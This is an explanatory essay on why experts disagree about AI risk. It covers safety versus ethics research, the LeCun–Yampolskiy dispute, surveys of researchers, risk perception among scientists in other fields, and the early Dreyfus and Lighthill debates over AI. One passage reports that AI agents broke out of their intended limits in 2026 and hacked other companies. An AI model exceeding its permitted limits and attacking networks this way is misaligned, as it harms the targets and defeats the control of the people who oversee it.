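- Both communities doubt that benchmarks measure what they claim to, so they could agree on what a test result proves.
- Safeguards can conflict. For example, some methods of reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups.
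- Releasing a model for anyone to run makes misuse easier, while keeping it private concentrates power in a few companies.
- Several AI systems can fail together even if each is safe alone. Only six of the papers that cross the divide discuss this.
- Competition discourages precautions, and outside auditors need both knowledge and the power to enforce their findings.

The researchers did not examine funding, which they acknowledge may be a main cause of confrontation.

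### Documented harm or anticipated harm

Safety and ethics researchers also rely on different evidence. *Whose Safety?* (2026), an analysis of about 6,400 papers, found that 93.8% of safety papers and 68.5% of ethics papers use automated measurements of models. Only about 1% of safety papers study people, 0.8% use data from deployed systems and 0.4% carry out an audit. Such evidence is much more common in work on harm to Black communities. Of the 77 papers that name these communities, 21% draw on human participants, 19% on deployed systems and 14% on audits.

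The argument for starting from documented harm is that other people can check it. If software wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person can be identified, an auditor can trace the cause, and a regulator can see whether a remedy works. A forecast of catastrophe cannot be checked in these ways, and people can invoke it to justify almost any use of money and attention. Many ethics researchers also object that spending resources on a speculative danger takes them away from people whom AI harms today, often those with the least power. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument.

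Critics also point to who benefits from warnings about AI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can make it safe. This is a good reason to examine their claims closely, but a warning that benefits the speaker can still be true. The evidence on documented harm also has weaknesses. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews or surveys of researchers, reports a shortage of research on human beings in both communities and warns against substituting simulations or incidental case studies.

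Safety researchers argue that it is useless to demand a record of past disasters if nobody could recover from one. Engineers work out what would make a bridge collapse before they let traffic cross it, and safety researchers want the same for AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group, has argued this for years. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and expected an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrived this decade. A society that waited for proof would then have very little time to act on it.

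The weakness of this comparison is that bridge engineers have tested materials and known loads, while safety researchers must infer the behaviour of future systems from present ones. Evidence on some of their predictions has started to appear. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name, describes AI agents at OpenAI that broke out of their intended limits in May 2026 and began hacking other companies in July. These incidents support the claim that capable systems may exceed their instructions. They are much weaker evidence for extinction, because an agent that breaks into a company's network is still far from unstoppable.

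How much proof to demand therefore depends partly on whether people could recover from a serious failure and try again. Two of the best-known computer scientists in the debate also disagree on that question.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy, and Kuyda against Huberman

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, thinks the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, puts it at 99%. Field (2025) cites the pair in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to show how widely experts differ. Both men are computer scientists, so a difference in discipline cannot explain the gap.

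Koçak and colleagues compared these groups' arguments as part of the podcast study that sorted premises into five types. Two language models separately read a summary of what each guest had said about AI and listed the guest's conclusions, the premises behind each one, stated or unstated, and how the premises fitted together. A third model compared the two versions and settled on a final one. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of these chains of premises and accepted 196 without reservation.

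The models next paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could hold both. When a pair was incompatible, the models searched for premises that contradicted each other. They then set aside any contradiction that would disappear if the speakers settled another one first. The remaining contradictions were the roots of the disagreement.

LeCun argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, so engineers can add safeguards at each stage, starting with systems about as smart as a cat. If some systems go rogue, he says, people can use well-behaved ones against them. Countermeasures have followed earlier technological breakthroughs, and he expects them to follow this one.

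Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a century or more, even though the system could rewrite itself. He assumes, without stating it, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. He adds that there is no second chance after an existential failure.

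The models found seven contradictions, of which three were roots:

- **A forecast:** will AI improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up?
- **A cause:** can well-behaved systems make the failure of a rogue one recoverable?
- **A fact:** does the history of countermeasures apply to a danger that allows no second chance?

The other four disputes, including the one over whether AI is more like a jet engine or a perpetual motion machine, followed from the forecast. Neither man disputed that extinction would be unacceptable. The third root is only loosely a "fact", since history can show that countermeasures worked before but not whether they would work for AI.

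The two conclusions also may not conflict. LeCun concluded that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Air travel, for example, has manageable risks and no guarantee of permanent safety. The conclusions conflict only when a single failure would kill everyone, and then the yearly risk matters enormously. If the chance of such a failure were 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of getting through a century. At 1% a year, it would have about a 37% chance. The dispute is about how low engineers can keep the yearly risk, and neither argument includes an estimate of it.

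The pair that Koçak and colleagues chose for AI companionship disagree about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. By the company's measurements, 80% of conversations made users feel better immediately. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist and podcaster, was concerned about the growing number of AI personas on dating platforms, because he values real human interaction and does not want AI to replace it. He did not dispute Kuyda's measurements, and all three contradictions that the models found concerned values. Even a perfect study of users' moods would not settle whether comfort from a machine is as good as comfort from a person.

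This comparison is rather lopsided, since Kuyda's argument has fifteen premises about loneliness and Huberman's has three about dating. Someone could welcome a chatbot for an isolated widower and still object to artificial profiles on a dating site. Many of the pairs on companionship had this problem. The two arguments truly contradicted each other in only 26% of those pairs, compared with 82% of the pairs on existential risk.

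Among the pairs that did, values and definitions made up 40% of the roots of disagreement about companionship and 15% of those about existential risk. Questions about causes were still the largest group on companionship, at 42%, so research on how chatbots affect their users would settle part of that dispute.

The study also found that guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. Working in industry may make people more optimistic, but optimists may also be more likely to take jobs there.

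### Several kinds of sceptic

LeCun expects very capable AI and trusts engineers to keep it safe. Other sceptics have different reasons. Morris (2026), in *VET*, classifies public discussion of AI by how favourable it is, how well people assume the technology works and where they expect it to lead. The four common narratives she examines are hype, doom, denial and normalcy. People who think AI does not work and people who think it works but will change society slowly may both dismiss talk of extinction, though they agree on little else.

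Some people who reject the extinction scenario still worry about AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen replied that he worried more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have set out the most developed sceptical position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools. They objected to utopian and dystopian writers who treat AI as something like a separate species.

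They have since put more emphasis on how fast AI is improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They classify responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. They argue that many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology because they also assume that superintelligence would sweep the obstacles aside. The opposite group takes only the obstacles seriously, treating existing institutions as fixed and wanting AI to fit around them.

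Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is whether trials can become quicker without becoming less safe. They also want societies to become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Part of this position is testable. Kapoor and colleagues think AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is widening. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. If the papers begin to pass, it will become harder to doubt that AI can automate AI research.

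The argument about obstacles is strongest for uses that somebody has to approve. A hospital can take years to adopt a new system, but an agent can break into a computer network without anyone's approval, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Resilience would help in both cases, since a well-defended network keeps out human and AI intruders.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

In a study by O'Donovan and colleagues, only about 3% of AI researchers' replies named existential risk as a main worry. Field suspected that many researchers were unconcerned because they did not know the safety literature. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses, two-thirds from academics. Ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

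Many respondents were unfamiliar with basic safety ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Those who knew less were also less worried. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

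The link is weak, though. The strongest correlation between familiarity and any of the main beliefs was −0.30, so familiarity accounted for at most about 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity with the "alignment problem", the best-known concept, had no significant correlation with any of these beliefs. Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were overstated.

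Ignorance may cause low concern, but the correlation could also arise because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Profession may also matter, since safety researchers know the vocabulary and worry more. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6 and academics averaged 3.3. The answers of the ten safety researchers in the sample could produce much of a weak correlation, and Field's published correlations pool them with everyone else's.

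An experiment in Field's survey tests the first explanation more directly. Respondents rated nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Views moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant.

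If ignorance were the whole explanation, the warnings should have had some effect. But each passage took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. Groups that small can reveal a large change of mind but will usually miss a small one. Some sceptics also had specific objections: one complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

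A longer event had more effect on newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and debate at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the book, so the result may reflect persuasion as much as better knowledge. But it suggests that people new to the subject change their minds more easily than informed people do.

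Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain the scepticism of some AI researchers who have never thought much about extinction, but it cannot explain the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. They spent months in structured discussion with worried specialists and still rejected their arguments. Koçak and colleagues note that the exercise brought little convergence.

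## Does training change how people judge technological danger?

Computer scientists, economists and policy researchers make similar forecasts about AI. Scientists from different fields have disagreed more about older technologies, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Surveys about these technologies also recorded where the scientists worked and, in some cases, who paid for their research or their views on society. Those details help to show whether training itself changes how people judge danger or something else explains the pattern.

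### Life scientists and physicists on nuclear waste

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Life scientists also rated environmental risks higher in general, wanted stricter environmental management and strongly opposed exposing people to risks without their consent.

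These differences were significant at the 5% level, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but a significance test does not show how large they are. An earlier report on what appears to be the same sample, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, gives some sense of scale. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with nuclear facilities and bitter disputes over their waste. They put the same questions about risk to other groups, including the public and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Scientists as a whole were much less worried than the public. Among the scientists, 43% said permanent storage of the waste posed only a slight risk or none, compared with 14% of the public and 8% of Sierra Club members.

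Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that a scientist's type of employer mattered independently of their field. Scientists at universities and in state and local government saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. Life scientists also differed significantly among themselves, as did physical scientists, on some questions, such as which public problems deserved priority.

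In every group except state legislators, people who scored higher on a short test about radiation saw less risk in nuclear waste, even after the researchers adjusted for age, income and a range of opinions. In Field's survey of AI researchers, by contrast, those who knew more safety concepts tended to be more concerned. What people learn may therefore matter more than how much they learn. The radiation test covered basic facts, while many AI safety concepts are themselves arguments for concern.

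### Four explanations

There are at least four reasons why biologists might worry more than physicists about nuclear waste, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Years of study teach people which dangers to look for and which evidence to trust | Students start with similar views and move apart as they study |
| Self-selection | People who already worry about living things choose biology | Views differ on the first day of the course and then change little |
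| Employer | Colleagues, managers and funders favour some conclusions | People with the same degree differ by workplace, and their views shift when they change jobs |
| Political values | Ideas about fairness and authority affect which dangers people take seriously | Gaps between fields shrink among people who share the same values |

A single survey of qualified scientists cannot separate these explanations. Suppose 60% of biologists and 30% of physicists say they are worried about nuclear waste. Perhaps 45% of each group were worried as new students, and their courses then made the biologists more worried and the physicists less. Or perhaps the figures were already 60% and 30% before the first lecture. To tell which, researchers would have to question the same people before, during and after their degrees.

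The same difficulty arises with employers. A chemical company may persuade its toxicologists that its products are safe, or it may hire people who already think so.

Statistical controls solve only part of the problem, because controlling for political values can hide an effect of training. If the gap between biologists and physicists disappears when researchers compare people with the same values, values seem to be the cause. But studying biology may have changed the students' values, in which case training would be the original cause.

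None of the surveys described here questioned the same people twice. They are useful for comparing people who share one characteristic, such as their field, but differ in another, such as their employer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it could eventually show whether their forecasts change when they leave a university for an AI company. Because it recruited people who were already experts, it can reveal little about the effect of training.

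### Toxicologists in industry, universities and government

Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things. Comparing them with one another holds training roughly constant, although some began as biologists and others as chemists or doctors. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed toxicologists in the United States for *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992). Similar surveys followed in Canada (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, *Intuitive Toxicology II*) and Britain (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996).

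All three surveys asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that it will cause cancer in people.

| Toxicologists who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Toxicologists in industry were the least likely to agree in every country. The Canadian and British gaps are weak evidence on their own. In Canada, where each group had 37 to 60 people, a 16-point gap between industry and universities would turn up by chance about one time in nine even if employers had no influence. The same pattern in three countries is harder to dismiss.

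In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical is generally a reliable guide to a human's, compared with 37% of academic toxicologists. Industry toxicologists had more faith than academics in animal tests in general, but less faith in a test that had found cancer. This combination suits a company that sells chemicals, because it gives weight to tests that clear a product and discounts those that count against it.

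There is also a scientific reason for treating the two kinds of result differently. Laboratories give animals very large doses, which can damage cells and cause cancers that small doses would not. Of the British toxicologists, 86% agreed that such studies overestimate the risk to humans for this kind of reason. But academics knew this argument too, so it doesn't explain why they reacted differently to a finding of cancer.

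Employers also differ in whom they hire and what work they assign. In Canada, academics did more research and less risk assessment, while industry toxicologists did more product testing. In Britain, women made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry group. For 27 of the 29 hazards, women were more likely than men to rate the risk as moderate or high. Gender or experience may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of employers.

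Neil, Malmfors and Slovic called the pattern an "affiliation bias" in *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter article on the American survey, and attributed it to the ambiguity of the science. If animal tests predicted human cancers reliably, toxicologists with different employers would have less room to disagree about a positive result.

Toxicologists in the Canadian survey interpreted the same data differently. Researchers gave them results from tests of an unnamed chemical on male and female rats and mice, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each of the four groups. Only eight people matched the original expert panel's verdicts on all four. Toxicologists who saw stronger evidence of cancer were also more likely to consider nuclear power stations a high risk to society. Nuclear power has nothing to do with tumours in rodents, so the link suggests that a general attitude to danger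 affected how they read the data. That attitude and three other traits, one of them gender, accounted for about 16% of the variation in their readings.

Toxicologists still had far more in common with each other than with the public. In the Canadian surveys, 82% of the public but only 51% of toxicologists were reasonably sure that a chemical that causes cancer in animals would cause it in people. This 31-point gap is about twice the one between toxicologists in Canadian universities and those in industry. Training is a likely cause, because toxicologists learn early that the dose determines the harm. Among the Canadian toxicologists, 94% rejected the idea that chemicals are either safe or dangerous, with nothing in between. Self-selection could also contribute, since people who fear chemicals may avoid working with them.

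### Ecologists and molecular biologists on modified crops

A smaller study, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues, 2007), compared scientists by both field and source of funding. The researchers interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists, each of whom sorted 36 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each level had a fixed number of places, so nobody could agree strongly with everything. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group scientists who had sorted the statements in similar ways.

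Nearly everyone held one of two perspectives. Thirty-one scientists stressed that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict the effects of modified crops, while 25 stressed that the crops are useful and pose no risks beyond those of ordinary crops.

| Scientists | Stressed unpredictability | Stressed usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists (all with public funding) | 13 | 0 |
| Molecular biologists with public funding only | 7 | 7 |
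| Molecular biologists with some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 15 |

The two rows for molecular biologists, who here include geneticists and biochemists, show the influence of funding within a single field. Those with public funding split evenly, while all but one of those with industry funding stressed usefulness. Kvakkestad and colleagues found this difference statistically significant.

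The first two rows show a difference between fields among people with the same kind of funding. Even among the narrower group of publicly funded university scientists who did basic research, all 11 ecologists stressed unpredictability, compared with two of the six molecular biologists. If field made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred samples. Field and funding therefore both seem to matter, although the sample was small and the researchers found the scientists by contacting institutions, not by random sampling.

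Training could plausibly produce this difference by teaching students in the two subjects different ideas of how predictable living things are. Ecologists study many species interacting outdoors over long periods, where surprises are normal. Molecular biologists study mechanisms inside the cell and change them in controlled experiments. But students fascinated by nature's complexity may be more likely to choose ecology in the first place, and the survey cannot rule this out.

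The effects of recruitment and influence are just as hard to separate in the workplace. All 11 scientists employed by GM companies stressed usefulness, while all six at an independent, non-commercial foundation stressed unpredictability. Kvakkestad and colleagues suggested that these organisations might hire scientists who already agree with them, influence scientists' views after hiring them, or both.

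The two camps seldom contradicted each other directly. Each felt strongly about points on which the other was nearly neutral. The first emphasized the complexity of ecosystems, while the second believed that the breeding method does not matter and that each crop needs judging on its own. They disagreed directly on only a few questions, including whether scientists already knew enough to judge the crops' environmental safety and whether industry research deserved trust. The dispute was partly about what to pay attention to, much like the one between AI ethics and AI safety researchers.

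### Values and cultural cognition

In the early 1980s the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people worry most about dangers that threaten their preferred kind of society. They predicted that egalitarians, who distrust concentrations of wealth and power, would take seriously any risk that a corporation or government agency imposes on others, while people comfortable with hierarchy would be readier to trust the authorities. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues later developed this idea into the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to believe claims about danger that fit the values of the groups they belong to.

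Scientists may be no exception. Barke and colleagues tested the influence of values in their study of radiation standards. Their sample included 872 scientists at American national laboratories, which develop nuclear technology, and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has often criticised it. All had a master's degree or a doctorate. Each chose between three accounts of how small doses of radiation affect cancer rates:

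- Below some threshold, radiation does almost no harm.
- Harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose.
- Small doses do more harm than their size would suggest.

The scientists first said which account was most likely to be true, and then which one regulators should assume when setting safety standards. Asking both questions helps separate beliefs about facts from judgements about how cautious to be.

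The threshold was the most popular answer to the factual question, chosen by 70% of the laboratory scientists and 48% of the Union's members. Among those who gave a definite answer to both questions, 53% of the laboratory scientists and 50% of the Union's members thought regulators should use a stricter assumption than the one they themselves believed. Fewer than 1% of either group preferred a looser one.

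Values helped predict who would be cautious. Among scientists who believed in a threshold, each extra point on a seven-point scale of egalitarian views raised the odds of choosing the strictest assumption by about 35%. Those who thought it acceptable for society to impose risks on individuals, and those who wanted experts to make the decisions, were less likely to choose it.

Field still mattered after Barke and colleagues controlled for these values and for age, gender and organisation. Being a life scientist nearly doubled the odds of moving from a threshold to the strictest assumption. This is evidence that politics alone does not explain the differences between fields. But the effect did not extend to smaller steps towards caution, and all the traits together explained only about 17% of the variation.

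After allowing for the other factors, the researchers found that neither Union membership nor laboratory employment made a significant difference to how far scientists shifted between belief and policy. The two organisations may still have had an influence, because the analysis explained only that shift, and the 22-point gap in what the two groups believed about a threshold came before it.

Whether scientists called themselves liberal or conservative had no significant effect either, even though the Union's members were much more liberal. This may be because the egalitarian scale, which included a question about shifting taxes towards corporations and the rich, already captured much of the difference between left and right.

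Jenkins-Smith and colleagues had reached a similar result about nuclear waste. Conservative state legislators saw less risk than liberal ones, but among scientists ideology made no discernible difference. However, the analysis controlled for people's opinions on closely related questions, such as whether the only solution was to stop producing new waste. If ideology had shaped those opinions, controlling for them would have hidden its influence.

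Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, gave ideology a larger role. They proposed that some American elites' growing fear of new technologies was partly a substitute for deeper criticism of American society. Barke and colleagues nevertheless cite their article as an exception to the general finding that scientists' views of risk follow their values. Both positions can be right if ideology divides politicians, journalists and other leaders more than it divides scientists. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found this difference between legislators and scientists.

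### The certainty trough

Training and employment may also affect how certain people are. In his history of nuclear missile guidance systems, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a "certainty trough". The people who produce the knowledge know its weak points, so they are fairly uncertain about it. People one step away, such as managers who are committed to the programme and see only the finished results, are much more confident. People who distrust the programme or support a rival technology are also uncertain. The name refers to the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research.

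Some of the evidence on older technologies fits. Canadian toxicologists relied on animal tests in their work but trusted a finding of cancer in those tests much less than the public did, and only 43% thought experts could accurately estimate the health risks of chemicals in the environment. In the study of modified crops, seven of the eight scientists who researched risks stressed unpredictability, compared with six of the 21 who worked on developing products. Both groups produce knowledge, but only the risk researchers study environmental harm. However, funding may explain much of this difference, because the type of research had no significant effect once Kvakkestad and colleagues controlled for funding.

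In the nuclear waste survey, Sierra Club members reported the most certainty in their beliefs about the risks, and scientists came second. This need not contradict MacKenzie's trough, which places critics of a technology on the uncertain side, because his idea concerns confidence in what a programme's supporters say about it. A campaigner can be sure that nuclear waste is dangerous and therefore doubt every official assurance about it. The scientists are also a poor test of the theory, since they came from fields as varied as medicine and geology and few of them can have worked on waste.

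Jenkins-Smith and Bassett (1994), in *Perceived Risk and Uncertainty of Nuclear Waste*, found that the less certain people were of their risk estimates, the more they revised them when they received new information. The revisions also favored higher risk, so perceived risk would tend to rise over time even if the news was balanced.

The evidence on AI is thin and mixed. At the Harvard event on existential risk, self-described experts changed their minds less readily than newcomers. If the people who build AI were the least certain about its dangers, they should have been easy to persuade, but self-described experts at a public debate may not build AI at all. Yann LeCun is a clearer counterexample because he has spent his career developing AI and all but rules out an existential catastrophe, although one outspoken scientist is hardly typical of the field.

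The wide spread of forecasts among AI researchers does not settle the question either, because the theory concerns how unsure each person is. Two researchers who answer 1% and 40% may each be completely sure. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found an even split between disagreement and individual uncertainty, but that figure combines all its experts.

The theory's positions also overlap in AI. An engineer at a leading AI company produces knowledge about the models and may own shares that depend on the models' success, and so belongs with both the doubtful insiders and the committed believers. A better test would compare the ranges that people who train models, people who manage or sell AI products and people who distrust the companies give around the same forecast. The panel already collects such ranges from computer scientists, AI company employees and the public.

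## Who was right when philosophers and computer scientists first clashed over AI?

Surveys record what experts believe at one time, but they rarely show whose beliefs were sound. The first public dispute about AI, which ran from the late 1950s to the mid-1970s, is a better test because enough time has passed to check its claims. Some participants made forecasts with dates, while others named things they said computers could never do. The sides soon stopped matching disciplines. A philosopher opened the attack on AI researchers, but their next two prominent critics were a mathematician and a computer scientist.

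### Simon's forecasts

In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" (quoted in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn*, 2020).

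Simon had some grounds for optimism. In 1957 a program that he and Newell had built with J. C. Shaw proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work of logic. A study of early AI forecasts by Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that some researchers were also optimistic because they thought it would be fairly easy to find out how the human mind worked, and that they could then copy it.

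### Dreyfus and tacit skill

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his brother Stuart worked at RAND, a Californian research organisation. According to Brey (2001), this connection led RAND to hire Hubert to assess its AI programme, which Newell and Simon led. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* recounts that Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic and delayed publishing the scathing assessment, but decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it.

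In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that programs across the field had early success with simple tasks and then stalled. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, but programs still could not choose the right meaning of a word from its context. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Another researcher's 1960 forecast that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years had not come true.

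Dreyfus thought the stall came from how the programs he examined worked. They went through possibilities one at a time, using rules of thumb called heuristics to skip the unpromising ones. He called this "counting out". Simon believed that chess masters did the same, and had published a record of a player thinking aloud. Dreyfus pointed out that the record began with the player simply noticing that an opposing rook was undefended. People consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus argued that half-noticed cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook, and that counting out started only afterwards.

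This skill is tacit, meaning that people have it without being able to state it as rules. Dreyfus thought human intelligence also depended on telling the essential parts of a problem from the incidental ones, and on tolerating ambiguity, as when a reader leaves a word's meaning vague until the sentence requires more precision.

He then made a more general argument about digital computers, which accept only explicit and unambiguous facts. Someone betting on a horse usually needs to know its age, jockey and past results. But occasionally the race depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to a plant or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

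| Kind of activity | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and context do not matter | Word-by-word translation, solving a maze by trial and error | Success |
| Explicit rules, few enough possibilities to work through | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading a typed page | Success |
| Explicit rules, too many possibilities | Chess, go, difficult mathematical proofs | A little progress |
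| Meaning depends on context | Translating ordinary language, solving riddles, recognising varied or distorted patterns | Failure |

Dreyfus wrote that significant progress in the last two rows would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only known example. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in extracting mercury encouraged them to spend centuries trying to make gold. He recommended that people and computers work together in the meantime, with the person spotting what mattered and the machine doing the counting.

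### Papert's reply and the chess game

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, thought the paper incompetent and replied at length. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, argued that the experience of playing chess shows little about how a brain does it and nothing about how a machine must do it. He also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. In the horse race example, Dreyfus was asking the computer to be infallible, which no person is. A human gambler who hasn't heard about the allergy loses the bet too.

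Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity could do. Papert accepted 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 for draughts. Looking six moves ahead therefore means examining about 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences in chess and 7⁶, or about 118,000, in draughts. Dreyfus considered this a difference in kind for practical purposes, while Papert considered it a difference of degree. The arithmetic partly supports both views, because a computer a million times faster could look about four moves further ahead in chess (30⁴ is 810,000), but no further unless it also became better at ignoring bad moves.

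While a second article by Dreyfus was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a line from his 1965 paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that the line was a statement of fact, not a prediction.

Dreyfus was right about the wording, but he had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that AI was close to its limit, and within about two years that evidence was out of date. Papert saw that this left Dreyfus with an awkward choice. If Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, current failures were an unreliable guide to the limits of computers. If it was not significant because it played worse than a world champion, the limit might be above most people's ability, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary human skill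 were not deluded.

Papert's defence of the researchers was less convincing. He wrote that Simon and other leaders of the field could more easily be accused of understating its potential than of exaggerating it, but he was writing in January 1968, just after Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion had passed.

The two men argued through papers, a memo and a newsletter, and nobody put the same questions to both of them. The chess game was the closest they came to an agreed test.

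### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, an official assessment of AI research in Britain looked more at the field's promise than its dangers. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had to decide which AI projects to support, and researchers in Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an American computer. The council's head, Brian Flowers, commissioned a report from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the report as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

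Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Part A was advanced automation, such as machines for industry, and part C was the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour. He approved of both. Part B was the building of robots and other general work meant to connect A and C. He thought it worthwhile only if it helped them, and he judged that it had not. He was disappointed, for example, that chess programs had reached only the standard of an "experienced amateur", though no program had come near that level when Dreyfus wrote.

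John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford University, argued in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the classification left no room for the field's main scientific aim, which was to study problem-solving in general, whether by a person, an animal or a machine. He also disputed particular examples. Lighthill had noted that ordinary engineering did better than AI at landing aircraft automatically. McCarthy replied that airports provide radio signals and a clear runway, whereas a machine landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows on it would need AI.

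McCarthy also conceded a good deal. He called progress "only moderately successful" and complained of researchers who publicised a program's feats without explaining how it worked. He wrote that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published mistaken predictions, and he wished they would express their hopes more cautiously. He had himself bet £250 that chess programs would improve markedly by 1978, and he lost.

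The council printed the *Lighthill Report* in 1973 with comments by four other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). In June the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London, in which McCarthy, Donald Michie and Richard Gregory defended AI against Lighthill. Critics therefore responded in print and on television, but only after Lighthill had reached his verdict, and no panel weighed their replies against it.

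Although Lighthill's report was two months' work by one person, it caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade, according to a note published with an online copy. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982. It led to funding under the government's Alvey Programme for computing.

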